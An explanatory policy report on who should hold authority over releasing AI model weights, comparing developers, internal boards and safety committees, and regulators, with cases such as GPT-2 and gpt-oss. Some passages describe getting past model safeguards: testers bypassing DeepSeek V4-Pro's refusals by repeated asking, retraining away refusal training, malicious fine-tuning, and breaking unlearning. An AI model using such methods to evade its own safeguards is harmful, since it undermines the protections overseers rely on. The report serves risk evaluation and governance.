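# Who should hold authority over model weight release decisions

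## What a weight release decision is and who makes it today

A weight release decision is a decision about whether to publish an AI model's weights, delay their release, restrict who gets them, or withhold them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that software uses to compute the model's output from a user's input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or change it by training it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface.

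Open-weight models are not necessarily open source, though people often confuse the two terms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. The weights matter most for the question of who should decide, because they are enough to run the model.

There is no settled answer on who should hold authority over weight release decisions. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gathered eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported that the dispute between supporters and opponents of openness was fading, but that there was still no agreement on who should take part in release decisions, or with what authority.

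### What publication changes

The developer of a hosted model keeps control after launch and can watch for misuse, block a user, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or switch the model off. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a model running on a user's own machines, where the developer can see little or nothing of what the user does with it.

Publishing the weights permanently ends that control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the change in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People can download copies, share them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. They can also remove the safeguards. Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often reverse that training with little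 effort. AISI's testers did not always need to reverse it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of their hacking tasks, they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Hardware limits who can use downloaded weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised chips, which together cost about $200,000, not including servers. But renting computing power is often easier, and smaller models can run on a personal computer.

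A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, but no one can take back weights that were wrongly published. A court could order the company to close its download page, but the copies already made would remain. A regulator can still correct a bad launch of a hosted model after the fact, whereas with open weights the outcome depends almost entirely on who holds authority before release.

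Permanence also has benefits. Users get a model that no company can alter or withdraw, and AISI itself relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Bateman and colleagues tentatively found no compelling evidence, as of 2024, that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. Open models have since become far more capable.

Formal authority over a weight release also depends on good security. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted launch, so the leaker determined when they became public.

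### Seven powers inside one decision

"Who decides?" sounds like a question with a single answer, but a release decision contains at least seven powers, and different bodies can hold them:

- proposing: putting a particular model forward for release, on particular terms;
- setting the standard: fixing what a model must satisfy before its weights may go out;
- testing: finding out what the model can do and whether it meets the standard;
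- advising: having a right to be heard before the release, with no power to stop it;
- vetoing: being able to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead;
- approving: being the body without whose consent no release may happen;
- hearing appeals: reviewing a decision and, if it was wrong, overturning it or sending it back.

Suppose a company finishes a model, and its head of research proposes publishing the weights. A government agency has already set a standard that bars open-weight models from giving an untrained person substantial help in breaking into a corporate network. An outside laboratory tests the model, strips out its safeguards as a determined user would, and reports a result close to the limit. A panel of security researchers advises waiting three months so that defenders can prepare. The company's safety committee could veto the release but chooses not to. The release also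 needs the agency's approval, which the agency refuses. The company appeals to a tribunal, which finds that the agency misread one of the tests and tells it to decide again. The agency then approves the release, and the company publishes the weights.

A body can block a release with either a veto or the power of approval, but the two differ when it fails to act because it is slow, understaffed or unaware of the plan. The release then goes ahead if the body only has a veto, but not if its approval is required. Because nobody can reverse a release, the choice between these powers may matter more than who sits on the body.

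Appeals also work differently here than in most fields. A company that successfully appeals a refusal can still release the weights, some months late, but a tribunal that overturns an approval achieves very little if the weights are already public. People who object to a release therefore have a useful right of appeal only if the developer must wait for the outcome.

The less visible powers, such as setting the standard and testing the model, can settle a case before it reaches anyone with a veto. A lax standard lets everything through, and a tester who never tries removing the safeguards will miss what the released model can do without them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, warned that when a developer chooses which outsiders may examine a model early, those outsiders may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.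 It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead. The board would take over part of the testing power and leave the decision to release the model with the developer.

### The default, and the case of GPT-2

Where no special rule applies, the developer holds all seven powers. It proposes the release, writes the standard, runs or commissions the tests, picks its advisers, and gives or refuses its own consent. Nobody outside can appeal. Bateman and colleagues observed that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most of the release decisions on highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. Privacy law, consumer protection and the prospect of lawsuits had influenced those choices, but such general laws do not give an outside body a part in the decision.

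OpenAI provided an early and unusually well documented example in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Companies and academics commonly published such models at the time, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version, with 124 million weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and abuse on a large scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

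OpenAI then began a staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and watches the effects of each before publishing the next. It published a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August. It gave the unreleased versions to selected partners, including a centre at the Middlebury Institute that studied how terrorists might use the model and a team at Cornell University that measured how credible readers found its output. OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to publish the full model.

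In November OpenAI published the full model, although the evidence about its risks was mixed. OpenAI reported that the Middlebury team had shown extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. However, readers at Cornell gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 of the version already public, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also argued that publishing the weights would help others build better detectors.

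That may well have been the right call. But OpenAI had never made detection a condition of release, so its detector's shortfall did not require it to withhold the model. In May it had listed the relevant factors, including demand for the model and the likelihood that others would copy it, and it alone decided how much each should count. The partners could advise OpenAI but could not veto its decision.

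People outside OpenAI disagreed about the staged release. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, told MIT Technology Review that the release had been "a useful experiment". Critics said withholding the model was pointless because others had already rebuilt it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A company acting alone therefore controls only its own copy, and can keep such a model from the public only until someone else trains and releases an equivalent. In its first announcement, OpenAI had asked governments to track the progress and spread of such systems, to give laboratories and governments better evidence for publication decisions.

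Developers still set their own terms for releasing weights. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

### Who publishes the strongest open weights

Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are American.

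Open-weight models trail closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap on a general capability index by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap may be longer, because closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with models they had not released. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index from January 2026 onward.

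For hacking, where the worry about misuse is most immediate, AISI estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI gave the second comparison less weight because it rested on fewer tests.

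A newer result supports this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found the gap between open-weight and closed models broadly unchanged, though publicly available models had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public since November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June, even with Moonshot's announced curbs in place. The curbs may have weakened the model, but they did not keep it below the closed frontier of five months earlier.

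Other testers see a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI puts it at 6-7 months in the same field (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A gap measured in months can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. On one demanding test of writing attack code, NIST, the US standards agency, recorded no successes in 41 attempts for Kimi K3, against an average of 20 for the leading models.

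Still, all these estimates imply that when a leading American company keeps its weights private, it delays the public release of a comparably capable model by months. AISI treats that delay as time for defenders to prepare. The delay ends when a different company, often in a different country, decides to release such a model's weights.

### Four questions for any candidate

Company leaders, safety committees, expert panels, national regulators, the European Commission's AI Office and international bodies could each hold some or all of the seven powers. This report compares them by asking the same four questions about each.

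Whoever decides whether to release a model's weights may not be independent. A company that gains customers or prestige from a release has a stake in the decision, and so may a government that wants its national industry to win.

Whoever decides whether to release a model's weights needs to know enough about the model. The developer has the weights, the training records and the staff who built it. Everyone else depends on what the developer shares and on having people who can interpret it.

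A decision to release or withhold model weights is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to accept it even when they dislike it. These include people who never agreed to the risk of a release and people who would have used a model that is withheld. An elected mandate, a fair hearing or a published explanation can give both groups such a reason.

A body's authority over weight releases also depends on whether it has power over the developer. An agency in Washington or Brussels may be independent, expert and democratically accountable, and still be unable to stop a company in Beijing from uploading model weights.

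## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

Many companies, researchers and officials want developers to keep their authority over weight releases. They argue that the developer knows the model best and can test it in ways that ordinary users cannot. To learn what a model could do after release, a tester should retrain it as an attacker would, which requires the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such tests a necessary step before an open release. They also report that Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct, but it shows a developer choosing a slower release because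 of what it knew.

Scientists have also long published results so that others can check them, and programmers have shared source code for decades. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some research on how models work requires the weights, and that scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the company retires it. Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing AI models, told the US government in 2024 that access matters especially for groups with no ties to the developer, because they are well placed to find risks. On this view, a developer that publishes weights is doing what authors normally do without a permit. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) adds that the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop such publication.

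Supporters also think that many developers deciding independently are safer than one gatekeeper. A regulator's mistaken block applies to a whole country, whereas if one company is too cautious, another can release a similar model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related argument when the company released Llama 3.1 in 2024. According to Bailey (2024), in *Open AI Models*, he argued that decentralised, open innovation is an American strength, and that closing models would hurt the United States and its allies more than it protected them.

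Having many deciders protects against wrongly withholding a model, but it makes a mistaken release more likely. Suppose ten companies have similar dangerous models, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging the danger and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes, making a dangerous model publicly available, is about 40%.

The remaining argument concerns competition. A company that hosts its model keeps control of it, so it can meet licensing and liability rules more easily than a company that gives its weights away. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that such rules would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has raised the possibility of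 regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that if the US government restricts American open models, other countries will build on Chinese ones.

### The open letter of July 2026

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations made much of this case to American policymakers in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or new limits.

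Google and OpenAI signed within days, although Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic on 22 July as united against open models. Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft's copy of the letter also lists Amazon and SpaceX. EconoTimes reported in *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) that Microsoft had counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. For example, Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips.

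The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked it not to treat distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as theft in itself. They did not say when a restriction would stop being premature or who should decide whether to release a model, but without restrictions that decision stays with the developer.

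On safety, the signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argued that closed models are also dangerous, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may be unable to detect their failures. If society depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights, they said, allow many more people to look for problems and build safeguards. They also argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks.

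The letter supports these claims with an analogy to open-source software and gives no test results. The analogy is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, programmers can fix it, and users who install the fix are safer. An update that removes a model's ability to break into other people's computers doesn't protect those people in the same way, because an attacker has no reason to install it. Open weights help defenders and attackers at the same time, and the balance depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws the model finds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders.

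In early December 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, also appealed to lawmakers, arguing that companies across industries benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But in a July letter to a Senate committee, BSA had asked for narrow safeguards on frontier models that pose national security risks (BSA, 2026).

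### Counting only the added harm

The most developed argument against restricting releases concerns marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Withholding a model's weights protects nobody from dangerous information that anyone can already read on Wikipedia.

One method for assessing the risk that open models add has six steps. The analyst names a specific threat and who would carry it out, estimates the risk that already exists without open models, and describes the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

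Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI as well. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and good defences were hard to find. Assessing marginal risk can therefore support restrictions as well as oppose them.

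Leaving the decision to the developer also places the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out part of the analysis. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though not that the studies were wrong. They advised policymakers to consider further intervention once research had reduced the uncertainty, if it showed a significant marginal risk. Missing evidence favours release under this approach, whereas a precautionary rule would favour delay by requiring the developer to show that a release is safe. The choice between the two matters most for a new kind of model, because there is little evidence about it yet.

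Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The capabilities of 2026 weaken the argument if open-weight models are compared with web search and older hacking tools, because the best models now add a great deal to what those tools offer. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability searches with open models. By December 2026, AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro had shown that an open-weight model could attack simulated networks. Those tests measured ability and not actual crime, but they make the low estimate from 2024 a poor guide to the current risk of hacking. The comparison with closed models is less settled, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*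 (2026) still describes the added risk of open weights over closed ones as unclear.

A new release may add very little to what public open-weight models can already do. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge that could aid misuse. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b added little to what people could already download. Yet the best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

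Small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous total, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each of ten releases made some kind of attack 10% more common, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make the attack about 2.6 times as common. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They also want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and the closest scrutiny for any open model that is more capable than the best closed models.

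The marginal-risk argument is still a good reason not to restrict a model that only repeats what others have published. But it is a poor guide to the first release that makes a dangerous ability permanently available, because evidence of real harm may appear only after the weights are released.

### From the NTIA report to the AI Action Plan

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on open models, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so in July 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to show that they would never be appropriate. A ban would also have made it harder to gather the missing evidence.

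NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when a model crossed them. Possible actions included barring publication of the weights and requiring a licence before release. However, NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and developers kept authority over release decisions partly because no other body was ready to exercise it.

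NTIA wanted officials to watch closed models for early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. For hacking, AISI estimated this lag at a few months, which is very little time to detect a danger, agree on a rule and enforce it unless most of the preparation is already done.

The Trump administration took a clearer position than NTIA, which had left room for a future government veto. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) described the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer". It also gave the government a role in promoting open models, which the administration valued for business, research and American influence abroad. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) contrasted this with the Biden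 administration, which the industry had seen as less friendly to open models.

Later policy largely continued in this direction. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the administration's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently excluded open-weight ones. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

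### Letting the law shape the developer's choice

A government can leave the release decision to the developer, without requiring approval in advance, and still change the developer's incentives. The most familiar way is liability. If a company expects to pay for harm caused with its model, it has a reason to test carefully and to withhold a model whose likely damage exceeds its likely profit.

Many supporters of open models oppose holding developers liable for what others do with the weights. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open developers would find such duties difficult or impossible to meet because they cannot monitor later use. The Abundance Institute would direct enforcement at particular misuses and the harm they cause, whether the model was open or closed. That approach avoids punishing a developer for someone else's crime, but it gives the developer less reason to hold back a dangerous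 model. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed a reward instead in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), which starts from two problems. American companies publish open weights irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around them and often choose Chinese models. The leading American labs also want to cooperate against theft and distillation of their models, but antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together, even on safety, could attract antitrust scrutiny.

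The labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal provision that would protect such cooperation from antitrust claims. Under it, two labs that noticed the same group of accounts harvesting answers from their models could compare records and block the accounts together. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection only to labs that promise to publish capable open-weight models at regular intervals, after each model has passed an independent evaluation of its risks.

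Independent evaluators would judge the risk, so a lab could not approve its own model. Someone would also have to judge whether a published model was capable enough to qualify the lab for the safe harbour, and whether a lab that published late had a good reason. Otherwise a lab could publish weak models late and still keep its protection. A public body with the power to withdraw the safe harbour could make those judgements, which would give it considerable influence over releases.

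Under this bargain, the developer decides whether to join, but once it joins, it can no longer withhold a safe model just because withholding is more profitable. A company that doesn't need the antitrust protection could stay out and publish whatever it liked. The proposal would therefore probably do more to get American models published than to prevent a dangerous release.

### The people who bear the risk

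The hardest objection to developer authority is that the people exposed to the harm have no say in the release. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients never agreed to that risk, earn nothing from the release and cannot appeal the decision. The developer may know better than anyone how likely such an attack is, but that knowledge does not entitle it to decide how much danger other people should accept.

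Defenders of developer authority can reply that most general-purpose technologies expose strangers to some risk, and that the public has its say by electing legislators who outlaw and punish misuse. A gatekeeper also makes decisions for people it hasn't consulted. If it blocks a model, a hospital may lose a tool that could have found a security weakness before criminals did. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, whereas open weights let other people change the model's behaviour.

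This reply is strongest for harms such as ordinary fraud, where a court can often identify the culprit and order compensation. It is much weaker for a large attack by someone untraceable, and the July letter's signatories concede that modified models are hard to trace. Being able to alter a released model also gives the patients no influence over the decision to release it.

AI Frontiers partly answers the objection. It accepts that, if necessary, the law could require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and document a decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Outsiders could then examine the evidence and the developer's reasons, but the developer could still publish the weights after an unfavourable evaluation.

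## Boards, safety committees and safety staff inside the company

A company can keep authority over its weight releases without leaving every decision to the chief executive. It can give some of the seven powers to a safety committee, its board of directors, or a trust with duties beyond profit. People inside the company can see the weights, the training records and every test result, and they can act before anyone proposes a release.

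A safety team inside the company can act before training begins, which matters a great deal for open weights. The team can ask the developers to filter hazardous material out of the training data, whereas a regulator who first sees the finished model cannot change what went into it. Tse and colleagues describe this filtering as one of the most durable safeguards, because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Safeguards that a developer adds after training are usually easier to remove. Some advanced methods make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering is not a complete defence, since a user can still give the model the missing information.

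Some companies also have bodies that may put other goals ahead of profit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors to its board. As part of their job, members of these bodies can oppose a profitable release because of the danger to the public.

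### Who decides at each company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews test results and recommends whether to deploy a model. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) also told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. In the terms used earlier, the group advises, the chief executive approves, and the board has a veto. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, refers to the same procedure.

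At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the two approve it and then inform the board and the Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

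The board and the Trust get a stronger role in one situation, when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already create similar risks. Both bodies must then approve the risk report. This marginal-risk argument is the one a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival, but it does not need a board vote.

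*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. The twelve companies include Google DeepMind, whose 2025 framework gives the decision on dangerous capabilities to internal councils for safety and compliance, and Meta, whose 2025 framework gives it to a leadership team. None of the twelve is Chinese, although the Chinese developer Z.ai has since helped write a framework for open-weight models.

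| Company | Who reviews and advises | Who approves | What the board or trust can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board committee can delay a release; board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both hear afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk is central to the case |
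| Google DeepMind (2025) | Teams that test the model | Internal safety and compliance councils | No role specified |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No role specified |
| Z.ai (joint framework) | Risk committees and review boards | The developer, with no office specified | No role specified |

These procedures mostly concern deployment in general, though OpenAI makes some provision for open weights. Before publishing the weights of a model it already hosts, OpenAI must review the model again if the earlier safety reports no longer apply. Its testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. But the same people who decide on other deployments still make the decision. Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, has no separate procedure for publishing them, and its policy treats weights mainly as something to protect from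 theft.

A general release procedure can fail when a company applies it to weights. If OpenAI's board reverses the chief executive's approval a few days after a release, the company can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall weights it has published. OpenAI's framework sets no waiting period during which the board committee can review a decision, so the committee has to learn of the plan and act before the weights are uploaded. Anthropic's board and Trust are in an even weaker position, because they ordinarily hear of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it.

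### The internal review of gpt-oss

The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how OpenAI applies its procedure to open weights. Before the release, a team at the company tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text.

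The team then compared the altered model with other models and with OpenAI's danger thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High in both fields, but it trailed o3 by only 1.2 points on the biology test described earlier. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models, but would not substantially advance them.

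OpenAI also asked outside experts, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, to review the method. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, created a new test of that skill, and replaced an outdated virology test. The Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after the malicious training. The final decision belonged to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or to someone he designated.

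The advisory group's finding probably mattered more for gpt-oss than it would have for a hosted model. OpenAI's framework offers three ways to protect a High model from malicious users: having the model refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use, or limiting access to trusted people. None is dependable once the weights are public, so if the group had found that gpt-oss was High, OpenAI would have had little basis under its own rules for publishing it.

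OpenAI put real effort into the right test, and outsiders improved it. But the company set the threshold, chose the reviewers, decided which of their recommendations to follow and judged the result. The reviewers assessed the method but could not veto the release. Because the result favoured release, the case does not show whether OpenAI would have accepted a result that weighed against release.

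### The open-weight framework of November 2026

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is an attempt to write rules for open weights specifically. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai. Under the framework, a developer places each model in one of three zones before release:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harmful purposes. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards.
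- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further protections. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host it while considering whether to publish the weights.
- Red: the model crosses a red line in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what the most capable misusers could make it do. It weighs these against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that helps people find software flaws might therefore be unacceptable at first but acceptable a few months later, once defenders have repaired most of the flaws it can find.

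The framework has no formula for combining these factors, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company eager to publish could judge a model green where a more cautious company would judge it yellow. The framework requires "authorization" for a yellow model but doesn't specify who should give it. Tse and colleagues support risk committees and review boards inside the company and call for outside audits of the most capable open-weight models, but the developer still chooses the zone.

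The boundary between green and yellow is especially important because the usual protections for yellow models depend on controlling access, and they stop working once the weights are public. A developer should therefore publish a yellow model's weights in full only after finding good reason to move it to green. If the developer later discovers the model belongs in red, it can do little more than warn the websites and companies that distribute copies.

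### Delays and dissent

Companies have delayed weight releases on safety grounds. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone its open-weight model to run more safety tests. The company released it as gpt-oss the following month.

Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. It had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would wait two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity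 Gains* contrasts the two-week pause with lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

Neither case shows an internal body overruling leaders who wanted to publish. Altman announced OpenAI's delay himself, and Tse and colleagues do not say who at Z.ai made the decision. A successful internal veto might never become public, since a company has little reason to announce a model it has decided not to release. Still, the documented delays are evidence that leaders sometimes choose caution, but not that a committee can impose it on them.

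OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and within five days the company announced his return. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The episode showed that a board with full legal authority may be unable to exercise it against the chief executive, the staff and the investors together, although the dispute was not about a weight release.

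Safety staff have less formal power than a board. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the safety framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It also accepts anonymous complaints, promises to protect those who make them, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. These rules help dissenting staff be heard but don't give them a vote on a release.

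Confidentiality rules can also discourage dissent. A developer has good reasons to enforce them, because a careless disclosure could expose model weights or instructions for a dangerous attack. But suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher over how they shared test results with an outside evaluator. The company is then judging the conduct of someone it employed to examine its own safety. Even if the dismissal is justified, colleagues who cannot see the evidence may become more reluctant to share concerns with outsiders, which would weaken an internal check even if the written procedure stayed the same.

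### Making an internal check work

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it reaches decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. Such a board can consist of employees or outsiders, and the company can give it anything from a right to comment to a power of approval.

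A board that can only advise may still have some influence, because its members can resign in public. In 2022 most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones, and Axon then paused the project. Resignation is a poor safeguard for weights, however, because members who learn of a release when the public does can embarrass the company but can't prevent the release.

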